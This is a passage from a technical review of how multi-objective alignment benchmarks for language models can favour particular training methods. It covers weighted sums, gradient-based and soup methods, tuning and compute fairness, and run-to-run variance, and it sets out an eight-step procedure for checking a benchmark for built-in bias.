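The weighted sum behaves as specified in this example, because equal weights make clarity and conciseness together count twice as much as accuracy. A weight above 0.5 on accuracy would reverse the direction of training. The real runs show something similar. On the pretrained Qwen2.5 model, training on accuracy alone gave scores of 0.535 on accuracy, 0.893 on clarity and 0.597 on conciseness, an average of 0.675. Training on the equal-weight sum gave 0.359, 0.992 and 0.969, an average of 0.773. The model trained on the sum shows interference, but it scores higher on the criterion it was trained on.

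The rule is less useful for predicting which objectives will decline in practice. Lu and Jiang compared how often the covariance was negative across training prompts with what happened on test prompts under the weighted sum.

| Objective | Dataset | Prompts with negative covariance | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 42% | Ended 0.04 below its start |
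| Accuracy | MATH-500 | Under 1% | Fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 |
| Pass rate | MBPP (short programming tasks) | 0% | Fell from 0.565 to 0.424 |
| Coverage | XSum (news summaries) | 2% | Fell from 0.241 to 0.054 |

The rule flagged the smallest decline and missed the three largest. Lu and Jiang say this is because the rule describes one step, not a whole run. That can't be the full explanation, since an objective that rises at every step should end higher. Some of the decline must come from effects that the idealised step leaves out. For example, the real steps may be too large for the approximation, or an update that helps on one prompt may harm responses to others because all prompts share the same network.

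They offer a second explanation for the differences between models, based on a condition under which training on the total converges. The condition involves a constant that grows with the probability the model already gives to the best response. The constant is positive only if that probability is substantial, but any exact response hundreds of tokens long normally has a tiny probability. They did not test this explanation directly because, as they acknowledge, the condition's other terms take too much computation on modern models. The differences between base models are well documented but still largely unexplained.

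Conflicting gradients do not seem to be the cause, because the gradients of the three objectives mostly pointed in compatible directions and became close to perpendicular as training went on. Methods designed to resolve gradient conflict therefore had little conflict to resolve.

MGDA is particularly weak in this situation because its shortest-average rule lets an objective with a small gradient dominate, as Li and colleagues describe. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is a tenth as long as the other, MGDA gives the shorter one about 99% of the weight. Objectives that are nearly solved tend to have small gradients, and clarity on MATH-500 soon nears its maximum. A benchmark with one hard objective and two easy ones therefore handicaps MGDA by design. This would explain slow progress on accuracy, but not the full drop in accuracy.

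### What the objectives can show

Most of the objectives in this study are rules about form. On both mathematics datasets, the objectives are accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and clarity means a boxed answer plus numbered steps or words such as "first" and "then". On IFEval and PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness is measured by word count.

Conciseness is an objective on all six datasets, and it starts at its maximum of 1 on each. A response scores 1 if it is shorter than the average response the model has written so far in training. Before training there is no average, so every response scores 1 and the score can only fall or stay the same.

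The moving average also makes conciseness scores hard to compare between methods. A 300-token solution scores 1 in a run that has averaged 400 tokens and 0 in a run that has averaged 250. When a run shortens its responses, it also lowers the average, which encourages further shortening. Since each score depends on the run's earlier responses, the attainable set and its Pareto front are not fixed. Token counts can be compared directly across methods. On MATH-500, accuracy-only training finished at 505 tokens, the weighted sum at 113, and training on conciseness alone at 2.

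Only one of the six datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, includes harmlessness, and its results show almost nothing about the trade-off with helpfulness. The toxicity classifier gave the untrained model 0.999, and both the weighted sum and COVER ended at 0.999. The word-count measure of helpfulness rose from 0.390 to 0.717 under the weighted sum and 0.742 under COVER, while conciseness ended at 1. COVER raises an objective's weight whenever the covariance between that objective's reward and the training update falls below a target, so it cannot distinguish a neglected objective from one with little room left to improve. Harmlessness scores barely varied, so their covariance was always near zero, and COVER raised the weight at every step until harmlessness held about 71% of the total.

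The evidence that the ranking of methods depends on the base model comes mainly from mathematics, where one objective is hard and the others are easy. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in a different way, and nobody has yet compared this many methods on that pair across several base models.

### How much tuning each method gets

IFEval is the other dataset on which Lu and Jiang report all ten methods, using the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and three training runs per method. They also trained the weighted sum with other fixed weights. The table includes one of those settings, with 0.55 on helpfulness, 0.25 on following the constraints and 0.20 on conciseness. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

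| Method | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.771 | 0.693 |
| Weighted sum, 0.55/0.25/0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 | 0.854 | 0.612 |
| Dynamic reward weighting | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.775 | 0.707 |
| Constraint method | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 | 0.691 | 0.582 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.414 | 0.000 |
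| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 | 0.432 | 0.068 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | 0.833 | 0.541 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 | 0.789 | 0.675 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.485 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 | 0.778 | 0.714 |

On IFEval, the Tchebycheff run collapsed to one-token responses. With equal weights and a best score of 1 on each objective, the Tchebycheff method should return the model whose lowest score is highest, but this model has the worst lowest score in the table. The result therefore reflects a failed training run rather than the rule, and a different learning rate might have prevented the failure. On MATH-500, with the pretrained Qwen2.5 model, the same method was more accurate than COVER (0.44 to 0.42), though its responses were three to four times as long. The published settings list one configuration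 for each rival method, whereas COVER appears with six accuracy targets on MATH-500.

The equal-weights run also fell well short of the highest average it could have reached. It averaged 0.771, while the run trained with more weight on helpfulness averaged 0.854. The comparison is approximate because the conciseness target moves, but conciseness accounts for only 0.018 of the 0.083 gap.

MGDA beats the equally weighted sum on average, 0.833 to 0.771. With weights of 0.55/0.25/0.20, however, the weighted sum matches MGDA to within 0.01 on helpfulness and conciseness and beats it by 0.07 on following constraints. The team has no such test for MATH-500, where COVER did best with a target that pushed the accuracy weight up to 74%. A fixed accuracy weight of 0.74 might have done as well.

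Researchers in multi-task learning had the same argument in 2022, when two studies found that specialised optimisers lost their advantage once the simpler method was trained carefully. Kurin and colleagues found that a well-regularised plain sum of the losses kept up with the specialised optimisers. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), found in large-scale language and vision experiments that the specialised methods gave no improvement beyond what ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses could achieve. They also warned about common training mistakes that produce misleadingly poor results.

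The main reply to the 2022 experiments came a year later, with the result from Hu and colleagues on models too small for their tasks. The two are compatible, because the result concerns which solutions exist, while the experiments concern what training found on particular networks. For alignment, this means that a single run with equal weights is a poor test of the weighted sum. A fair baseline includes several weight settings and the same search over learning rates and penalties that the developers of the new method ran for their own method.

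Memory-saving shortcuts can also put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Storing a full gradient for each objective multiplies the memory needed for training, so Li and colleagues use only last-layer gradients, and Lu and colleagues use only middle-layer gradients. Two papers' results for "gradient-based" methods may therefore rely on gradients from different parts of the network.

### Shared settings that suit one method

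Giving every method identical settings may still be unfair if the developers chose those settings for their own method. Lu and colleagues propose two methods, the second of which needs the objectives' gradients to be additive. To test it, they removed the KL penalty from the rewards, used a declining learning rate, and in effect switched off clipping, the usual limit on the size of an update. They also trained new weighted-sum baselines, whose results differ sharply from those in their first experiment. The table shows the REINFORCE runs with equal weights, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run.

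| Run | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, first experiment | 0.798 | 872 | 0.994 |
| Weighted sum, second experiment | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| Gradient-based method, second experiment | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |

In the second experiment, the new method beats the weighted sum on all three measures. Against the weighted sum from the first experiment, it is level on accuracy, but its responses are 38% longer and much less clear. The change of settings seems to have hurt the baseline more than the new method helped. With GRPO, however, the gradient-based method (0.836, 650 tokens, 0.980) beats the equal-weights baseline from either experiment.

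Using the same KL coefficient for every method can also penalise some methods more than others. Lee and colleagues point out that, with two objectives, a rewarded-soups model trained on one objective gets the full reward for it, while a single model trained on random weights gets each reward at an average weight of one half. The same KL penalty is therefore roughly twice as strong relative to the reward for the single model. They prove this exactly for a model that ignores its weights, in which case the coefficient should be halved. The shared coefficient put their own method, MAESTRO, at a disadvantage. Lowering it improved MAESTRO's results, although those runs also allowed more movement from the starting model, which may account for some of the gain.

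They also checked whether their shared learning rate favoured MAESTRO by repeating the comparison with Bone Soups, the strongest rival, at three learning rates. MAESTRO had the better Pareto front each time. This test takes little extra work and rules out one of the most likely sources of an unfair lead.

### Baselines that fail when rebuilt

When a method's code is not public, other researchers have to write their own version. Lu and colleagues rebuilt PAMA from its paper, and their version reached an accuracy of 0.34 to 0.38 with responses of more than 1,900 tokens, while every other method scored between 0.76 and 0.85. In the later study by Lu and Jiang, Qwen3-8B scored 0.31 before training, with responses of about 1,900 tokens. If the two papers used the same version of the model, the rebuilt PAMA had learned almost nothing. PAMA's developers had tested it on much simpler tasks, such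 as writing longer and more positive film reviews. The score alone is not enough to tell whether PAMA does not transfer to mathematics or something went wrong in the rebuilding.

Lee and colleagues had the same trouble with MO-ODPO, which, like MAESTRO, takes the user's weights from the prompt. They tried three learning rates, three ways of drawing the weights and two values of another setting, but its front still collapsed to a small area. The original work used a larger model and trained all of its parameters, not just a small adapter. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the collapse as a property of their set-up and leave MO-ODPO out of their main results, where including it could have made their own method look much better by comparison.

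Bone Soups raised two other problems. Its released code tunes one step, the extrapolation of the merged model, on validation data that overlap the training data. This could inflate its results, so Lee and colleagues switched the step off. That removed the possible bias, but they then tested a reduced version of Bone Soups that its developers never recommended. The front of Bone Soups also collapsed at a mixing value of 0.6, which the original paper suggests as the best, so Lee and colleagues used 0.7. At 0.6, MAESTRO's lead would have been much larger, but it would have been much weaker evidence that MAESTRO is the better method.

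### One run or several

Reinforcement learning gives different results when a developer repeats it with a new random seed, as Lu and Jiang's results show. In their main comparison on the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses one run per method, COVER's accuracy ends at 0.42, 0.04 below its peak, while the weighted sum's accuracy falls 0.14 from its peak. COVER has no clear advantage in a separate experiment with three runs per method, where it ends at 0.353 after losing 0.157, and the weighted sum ends at 0.359 after losing 0.141. The experiments differ in length (560 training steps against 315), so chance may not be the only reason for the change, but no three-run average for COVER on this model, at any target, has a loss as small as 0.04.

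Larger models can be even less stable. On Qwen2.5-7B, the weighted sum had a final accuracy of 0.299 with a standard deviation of 0.212 across three runs. COVER's best-behaved setting reached 0.449, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The standard error of this 0.15 gap is about 0.13, so three runs are not enough to establish that COVER is better.

The test set adds more noise. Lu and Jiang hold out a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves 100 problems on MATH-500. An accuracy near 0.5 on 100 problems has a standard error of 0.05. Differences between methods are somewhat more reliable than that, because all the methods face the same problems. Lu and Jiang also evaluate every five steps and define the peak as the best result of the run. The highest of about 60 noisy measurements will usually exceed the true peak, so even a model that stopped changing would appear to have lost accuracy.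 This effect probably accounts for some of the 0.059 loss under accuracy-only training.

Lee and colleagues average their main metrics over five runs, so each lead can be compared with the variation between runs. On BeaverTails prompts scored for harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's hypervolume lead over Bone Soups is about 1.1, well above the standard deviations of 0.221 and 0.107. On the Reddit summaries, its lead is 0.008 and its standard deviation is 0.111, so the two methods are tied.

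### Unequal compute

Training compute differs widely between families of methods. Lee and colleagues report the GPU hours each method needed for the harmlessness–helpfulness task on BeaverTails.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one run for each of 11 settings | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |

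The weighted sum's total of 101.94 hours is the largest mostly because it covers 11 training runs. Each run takes about 9.3 hours, which is about what MAESTRO needs in total, and rewarded soups takes exactly two such runs, one per objective. A developer who already knows what balance users want needs only one weighted-sum run, which takes about as long as MAESTRO.

A benchmark can give every method the same compute or require every method to cover the same settings, and the choice affects which methods it favours. If every method gets 9 GPU hours, the weighted sum can train only one model, which will do badly on any metric that covers the whole grid. If every method must cover 11 settings, the weighted sum gets 11 times as much training as MAESTRO, so a tie would be impressive for MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues take the second approach, and their plots show MAESTRO matching or beating the separate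 runs. But their five-run tables omit the weighted sum, perhaps because repeating all 11 settings five times would take about 510 GPU hours. As a result, the baseline that needs the most compute has the least evidence about how much its results vary.

These totals do not include the search for good settings. MO-ODPO's three learning rates, three ways of drawing weights and two values of a further setting make 18 combinations, and searching all of them would take far more compute than the final training run. The table therefore understates the compute needed by a method that requires a new search for every task, and how much a method that works without one would save.

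## Checking a benchmark for built-in bias, step by step

An evaluator can find most of the biases described in the preceding sections without retraining any language model. Each of the eight steps below changes one benchmark choice and holds the rest fixed. The resource estimates assume a benchmark like the one PARM uses, with two objectives, 1,500 test prompts and 11 weight settings. Comparing five methods produces 82,500 responses. The evaluator needs to keep them all, with their scores.

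| Step | What it needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down whose preferences the metric represents | Some knowledge of the users | An hour or two |
| 2. Add a coin-flip baseline | Average scores of the single-objective models | Seconds |
| 3. Resample the prompts | The scores of every response | Minutes |
| 4. Rank all methods under several metrics | Average scores of every model | Minutes |
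| 5. Re-score the responses with new scorers | Stored responses | One pass of each new scorer over 82,500 responses |
| 6. Stretch one objective's scale | Average scores of every model | Seconds |
| 7. Repeat on a second base model | New training runs for every method | About 190 GPU hours per round of training, before tuning |
| 8. Run the methods on problems with a known front | A small program | Minutes of computing, plus the programming |

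The figure for step 7 is the sum of the GPU hours that Lee and colleagues report for six methods on one task.

### Step 1: write down whose preferences the metric represents

Before looking at any results, the evaluator writes a sentence or two about who the users are and what would satisfy them, then checks that the metric follows from this description. "Our users would give up four points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness" leads to the inner-product score with weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness. "Our users reject any response below 0.5 on harmlessness" leads to a pass rate. "Our users choose from a menu, and none of them would accept a model worse than the untrained one" leads to hypervolume measured from the base model's scores. If a metric fits only a description that nobody would defend, it gives the matching aggregation method an unjustified advantage.

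Writing the sentence can also expose two exchange rates where there should be one. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, use a coding agent to improve a harness, which is the program around a language model that builds its prompts and processes its responses. Their objectives are accuracy, safety and token use. During the search, saving 1,000 tokens counts as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy (an appendix also gives a setting that makes it worth ten). But they rank the finished harnesses by a score proportional to

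accuracy × safety ÷ ln(tokens).

MoMHa's harnesses average 0.539 on accuracy and 672 tokens per example on the seven synthetic skill tasks. Using 1,000 more tokens would raise the logarithm of the token count by 14%, so accuracy would have to rise by about 7.5 points to keep the score the same. A competing method that accepted 1,000 extra tokens for each point of accuracy, as the main text does, would look wasteful in the ranking.

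### Step 2: add a coin-flip baseline

The coin-flip baseline uses a weighted coin toss to assign each whole conversation to one of two models, each trained on a single objective. Its average scores lie on the straight line between the two models' scores, so the evaluator can calculate them without generating any responses. If a new method can't beat this baseline, its apparent lead comes from how the metric counts models.

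Suppose the two single-objective models score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), and a new method adds a balanced model at (0.6, 0.55). Hypervolume measured from (0, 0) rises from 0.32 to 0.46, an apparent gain of 44%. But choosing randomly between the two old models, with probabilities in steps of 0.1, gives 11 policies with a hypervolume of 0.54, which is more than all three models reach without randomization.

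That comparison favours the coin, which has 11 policies against three. The fair version allows both sides every possible mixture. The area under the line between the two old models is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.565.

The new model bends the line outwards, and the area becomes

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.55)/2 + 0.3 × (0.55 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5825.

The 3% gain is real, because a coin flip that matches the new model's score of 0.6 on the first objective scores only 0.50 on the second, where the new model scores 0.55.

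Researchers who study routing already work this way. A router sends each prompt to one of several language models to save money. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) plots every model and router by average cost and average quality. Its baseline, the Zero router, picks among the models at random, in the proportions that give the best average quality for a given cost. A router counts as significant only if it beats the Zero router. The summary metric also credits each routing system with random mixtures of its own settings, then averages the resulting quality over a cost range that all systems share. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) still scores routers this way.

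If the new method's single-objective models are better than its rivals', its lead may have nothing to do with how it handles compromises. Comparing each method with coin flips between its own single-objective models shows what its compromises add, while comparing it with coin flips between the best single-objective models from any method shows whether the developer needs it at all. With three or more objectives, a standard linear-programming routine can check whether some mixture of the other models matches or beats a given model on every objective.

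### Step 3: resample the prompts

The new model's lead over the coin is 0.05, which could be luck. To check, the evaluator draws 1,500 prompts at random from the 1,500 test prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculates all three models' averages and the gap between the new model and the line. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range of gaps. If the middle 95% of these gaps are above zero, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the lead.

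Whether the gap can be distinguished from zero depends on the number of prompts. Suppose the gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,500 prompts, its standard error is 0.013 and the 95% range runs from about 0.025 to 0.075. With 100 prompts, the number *MAVIS* uses to compare its method with PARM, the standard error is 0.05 and the range runs from −0.05 to 0.15. About 400 prompts are enough to distinguish a gap of this size from zero.

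A method that submits 11 models has nine chances to beat the line between its two end models. If all nine truly lie on the line and their errors are independent, the one with the most favourable error will appear about 1.5 standard errors beyond it on average. On 100 prompts that is 0.07, more than the gap in the example. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the prompts to pick the most promising model and the other half to test it. Resampling prompts also doesn't capture the variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training.

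The same test applies to claims that a front has a dent, except that the middle model should now fall below the line. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) make such a claim in *Evolutionary Soups*. They train one expert model per objective, then add a small network that decides how much each expert contributes at every layer. An evolutionary search keeps the 20 best versions of that network, and each user gets the version that suits their weights. They argue that this search reaches parts of the front that no weighted sum can, and cite as evidence a largest weighted shortfall about 20% lower than that of rival methods.

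A lower shortfall doesn't show that the front has a dent. In the worked example, where the new model lies beyond the line, adding it also cuts the average shortfall by 20%, and coin flips between the two old models cut it by 34%. Kong and colleagues have no coin-flip baseline in their main comparison. Their scores for three sample responses to a question about hacking a network show a large bulge instead of a dent, though one prompt can't establish the shape of a front. The helpful extreme scores (0.91, 0.18), the cautious extreme (0.30, 0.79) and the balanced response (0.65, 0.74). A weighted coin flip between the extremes that matches the balanced response on the first score averages 0.44 on the second, so the balanced response is 0.30 beyond the line, and equal weights would select it.

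### Step 4: report every rank

The evaluator next ranks all the methods under several metrics and reference points, and publishes the whole table. A sensible minimum is the inner-product score, the largest weighted shortfall, and hypervolume from both a near and a distant reference point. It is a warning sign if the top-ranked method changes between metrics that fit the purpose written down in step 1. The worked example shows how much the choice of metric can matter. In it, each user gets the available option that is best under the metric in question, and the averages cover the usual 11 weight settings.

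| Metric | Two old models | Old models and new model | Coin flips between old models | Coin flips among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from zero | 0.320 | 0.460 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| Inner-product score | 0.741 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.743 |
| Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) | 0.159 | 0.128 | 0.105 | 0.100 |

With coin flips, the new model's contribution falls from 44% to 3% on the first metric, stays at 0.3% on the second, and falls from 20% to 5% on the third.

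Every method also needs to be able to choose among its own models in the same way. Evolutionary Soups picks the best of its candidates for each user, by weighted sum or by largest shortfall, whereas rewarded soups uses the user's weights directly as mixing proportions. Kong and colleagues estimate that using the weights directly loses up to 24.7% of the attainable utility on their summary task. Some of their lead could therefore come from this selection step, which any method could copy by choosing among its models on validation prompts. Ishibuchi also recommends comparing algorithms at many stopping points. Studies in his field have stopped after anything from 100 to 230 million evaluated solutions, depending on the kind of problem. For alignment, that means ranking the methods at several training checkpoints.

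Mukherjee and Tanjim published such a check after reviewers asked whether MoMHa led only because of the headline formula. They re-ranked 14 variants using stored results. They describe five additional ways of combining the scores, but their results list seven settings of four kinds. The table shows MoMHa's rank on their own synthetic tasks and on seven public benchmarks.

| Way of combining the scores | Synthetic tasks | Public benchmarks |
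|---|---|---|
| Headline formula | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, with an accuracy weight of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 | 1 | 2 in all four settings |
| Accuracy × safety, ignoring tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Headline formula with a separate safety score for each task | 1 | 1 |
| Count of Pareto dominance | 1 | 3 |

This is good evidence that the formula did not create MoMHa's lead. MoMHa ranks third, behind two other versions of itself. The search used a weighted sum as its reward, but weighted sums are among the less favourable settings for MoMHa on the public benchmarks, so it did not gain there from matching its training formula.

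The check is incomplete, though. The accuracy weight never goes above 0.7, and with all the weight on accuracy, DSPy, an automatic prompt optimiser, would lead on the synthetic skill tasks by 0.542 to 0.539. Ranks also don't show the size of a lead. The headline formula multiplies every task's score by the method's overall safety score, even on programming problems, and Mukherjee and Tanjim acknowledge that this favours safer methods everywhere. On the public benchmarks, MoMHa scores 66% higher than MH, a harness search that targets accuracy alone, but dividing out the safety factor (0.781 for MoMHa and 0.569 for MH) reduces that lead to 21%.

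The rank table leaves out a hypervolume result that reverses the order of MoMHa and DSPy. MoMHa has the highest hypervolume of the 15 variants, at 0.481, and DSPy has the lowest of the outside methods, at 0.181, because token efficiency counts as zero above 1,632 tokens. But DSPy has the most volume that no other variant covers, at 0.0104 to MoMHa's 0.0098. A developer who can use long prompts might reasonably prefer DSPy.

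### Step 5: re-score the stored responses

In this step, the evaluator re-scores the same stored responses with reward models or judges that played no part in training, then ranks the methods again under the same metric. One result to look for is a collapse like that of Rewards-in-Context when Lee and colleagues re-scored their responses.

The new scorers need different training data, and preferably a different design, so that they don't share the old scorers' quirks. An evaluator can easily check for one common quirk, higher scores for longer responses, by measuring how strongly each scorer's output rises with length on the base model's responses.

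The re-scoring should also cover the closest competing methods. In MoMHa, one language model judge supplied the safety scores for both the search and the evaluation. Mukherjee and Tanjim re-scored the safety responses of MoMHa and MH with a second judge, on 120 examples across three tasks. The two judges agreed well, with a Cohen's κ between 0.77 and 0.94 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). MoMHa kept a lead of 0.32 to 0.39 over MH, which settles that comparison. But the second judge did not score TextGrad, the closest method to MoMHa on safety, at 0.747 against 0.781. Re-scoring it on only 120 examples would not separate the two, because each score would have a standard error of about 0.04.

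### Step 6: stretch one objective's scale

The inner-product score is the sum of one part for each objective, so the evaluator can calculate how far a scorer's arbitrary units must be rescaled to reverse a ranking, without testing individual rescalings. Suppose method X gets 0.50 from the first objective and 0.30 from the second, and method Y gets 0.44 and 0.34. X leads by 0.80 to 0.78. X is ahead by 0.06 on the first objective and behind by 0.04 on the second, so Y overtakes X once the second objective's scores are multiplied by more than 0.06 ÷ 0.04, or 1.5.

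To judge whether 1.5 is worrying, the evaluator compares the spread of the two scorers' outputs on the base model's responses to the same prompt. If one spread is more than 1.5 times the other, putting the scorers on a common scale would be enough to change the winner. Large differences do occur. On the prompt that asked for a senator's home address, the gap between answering and refusing was 4.5 times as wide on harmlessness as on helpfulness.

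Stretching the score scales doesn't change a hypervolume ranking if the reference point moves with them, so hypervolume needs a stronger test. Reward models learn from rankings of pairs, so any transformation that preserves order gives a plausible alternative scale. One option is to replace every response's score with its percentile among the base model's responses, then recalculate the averages and the reference point. Stretching also doesn't change a ranking based on a product of scores, like the MoMHa formula, but that ranking still depends on where zero falls on each scale.

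A reversal in this step indicates bias only if the original scale was arbitrary, so the evaluator should skip the step when the scores have known monetary values.

### Step 7: repeat on a second base model

The evaluator retrains every method on a second base model, preferably from a different developer. Each method should get the same number of trial configurations, chosen on the same validation prompts. Training all six methods once takes about 190 GPU hours, so trying three learning rates for each would take about 570. If compute is short, retraining the two or three leading methods is more informative than running all six with poor settings. A change of winner that persists across training runs is a warning sign of built-in bias.

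The MoMHa results show why this step is worth doing. Changing the scoring formula never moved MoMHa below third place, but changing the language model did. Mukherjee and Tanjim used a single small model to find their harnesses, then ran them unchanged on 12 models. MoMHa had the best average score and came first on eight of the 12, but on o4-mini it came ninth of 11 methods, scoring 0.165 against 0.324 for DSPy. They attribute this to reasoning models writing long chains of thought regardless of the harness's instructions, which favours a tool with lighter prompts.

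Testing on a second model is less useful if the competing methods aren't run on it too. Kong and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B for their main comparison and added Qwen2-7B only when comparing Evolutionary Soups with modified versions of itself. One of those versions trains the network by gradient descent, and they took its results from an earlier paper. Their conclusion that evolution beats gradient descent could therefore reflect different settings, a possibility that tuning both versions equally would rule out.

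### Step 8: run the methods where the answer is known

On a small problem with a known front, a surprising result must come from the method's code, its settings or the metric. Two curves from earlier sections are enough. The quarter circle r₁² + r₂² = 1 bulges outwards, and the curve r₂ = (1 − √r₁)² has a dent. A "model" here is a single number between 0 and 1 that selects a point on the curve, so training takes seconds. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, correct implementations give the following results.

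| Front | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | (0.970, 0.243) | (0.872, 0.489) |
| Dented curve | (1, 0) | (0.754, 0.017) |

If a method misses the point it should reach, the evaluator has to fix the code before trusting its other results. A method that passes both tests and then collapses on the language task, as the Tchebycheff run on IFEval did, probably has a training problem, in which case its score is not evidence about its aggregation rule.

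The two curves can also be used to check the metric. The weighted sum has the higher inner-product score on both, so a benchmark that reports only that score can't support any claim about dents.

A language model's own front is harder to know, but evaluators can estimate how far a weighted sum could get. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the best possible gain under a KL penalty depends only on the base model's responses and their scores. For a fixed prompt, the gain on any score is

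Cov(score, m), where m = exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ average of exp(reward ÷ β).

The covariance and the average are both taken over the base model's responses. The measured score can differ from the reward that training optimises. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to study flawed reward models, but it also works for several objectives. The evaluator sets the reward to the weighted sum of the objectives and measures each objective in turn, which gives one point on the best attainable front for each weight setting.

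The door example from earlier is a quick test. The base model gives the full answer, the refusal and the partial answer equally often, so it averages 0.48 on both objectives. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and β = 0.1, the covariances are +0.22 for helpfulness and −0.21 for harmlessness. The predicted averages are 0.71 and 0.27, matching the exact solution.

On safety and summarisation tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that GRPO and PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed well below the limit. Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it. The estimated limit is therefore a strong control for multi-objective benchmarks. If a new method beats a PPO-trained weighted sum but stays below that limit at the same KL divergence, it has not reached anything that weighted sums cannot, and it may simply train better.

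The estimate needs many samples. With n responses per prompt, it can't represent a policy whose KL divergence from the base model exceeds ln n, which is 4.9 for 128 responses. At 128 responses per prompt, 1,500 prompts require generating and scoring 192,000 responses, though the same responses can be reused for every weight setting.

### Which steps recent papers carry out

Lee and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and Mukherjee and Tanjim all published papers between August and October 2026. None of the three papers includes, in its main text, a coin-flip baseline, a resampling test against the line or a control with a known front. The table covers the other steps.

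| Step | Lee and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Mukherjee and Tanjim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose of the metric | The prompt presents weights as priorities, the metric treats them as exchange rates | Two kinds of utility, without evidence from users | An explicit price for tokens, but a different one in the ranking |
| 4. Several metrics | Four metrics, one reference point | Three metrics, one reference point | Eight ways of combining scores, and hypervolume |
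| 5. New scorers | New reward models for every method | A language model judge on one task | A second judge for two methods |
| 6. Stretched scale | Not in the main text | Rescales rewards to 0–1, without testing other scales | Partly, through four weight settings |
| 7. Second base model | One base model, with three learning rates for two methods | A second model for its own variants only | 12 models |

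Three papers are too few to describe a field, and one of them doesn't train models at all. The most common checks in them are extra metrics and extra judges, which reviewers can easily ask for. None of the three uses a coin-flip baseline, which takes less work than either.

The papers also differ in how many models each method may submit. Kong and colleagues evolve 20 solutions for two objectives and 40 for three, but evaluate rival methods at 11 and 21 weight settings. Letting every method use all mixtures of its models, as in step 2, would remove most of the advantage of submitting more models from the hypervolume comparison.

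### False alarms and missed ones

A coin flip between models can have good average scores and still give unacceptable responses. Suppose that, in the worked example, every response scores close to its model's average. The new model's responses then score about 0.55 or more on both objectives, while every coin-flip response scores about 0.2 on one of them. For a user who needs both qualities in the same response, the new model is worth about 0.55 and the coin flip about 0.2, so the 3% gain in hypervolume badly understates the new model's advantage. This is less of a problem for routers, because a company's bill is the sum of what its prompts cost. When the purpose in step 1 concerns individual responses, the evaluator should apply the user's utility to each response before averaging. The coin flip will then probably score lower than the new model.

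A change in ranking can reflect a real difference in purpose. A hospital that requires a minimum level of harmlessness needs a different model from a company that trades the objectives off at a fixed rate. The change becomes a problem when a paper treats one of the two rankings as the general answer.

Noise often creates apparent dents. If four models truly lie at equal distances along a straight line, and each has independent measurement error of the same size, the plot will show at least one apparent dent 87% of the time. With 11 models, it is almost certain to show one. An evaluator should therefore ignore dents that the resampling test in step 3 can't distinguish from zero, and should repeat the training before believing the rest.

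Tied methods also produce reversals. If an evaluator compares two equally good methods under seven independent metrics, their order will change at least once in 98% of cases. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure is lower, but if two methods' scores differ by less than the variation between runs, a reversal means only that they are tied.

The steps can also miss a bias when all the methods in a benchmark are alike. The ranking of the four methods in the PARM comparison could hold under every metric, scorer and base model, and the benchmark might still be unfair to a constraint method it left out. The evaluator can guard against this by including at least one method from outside the leading family, tuned with the same care as the others.
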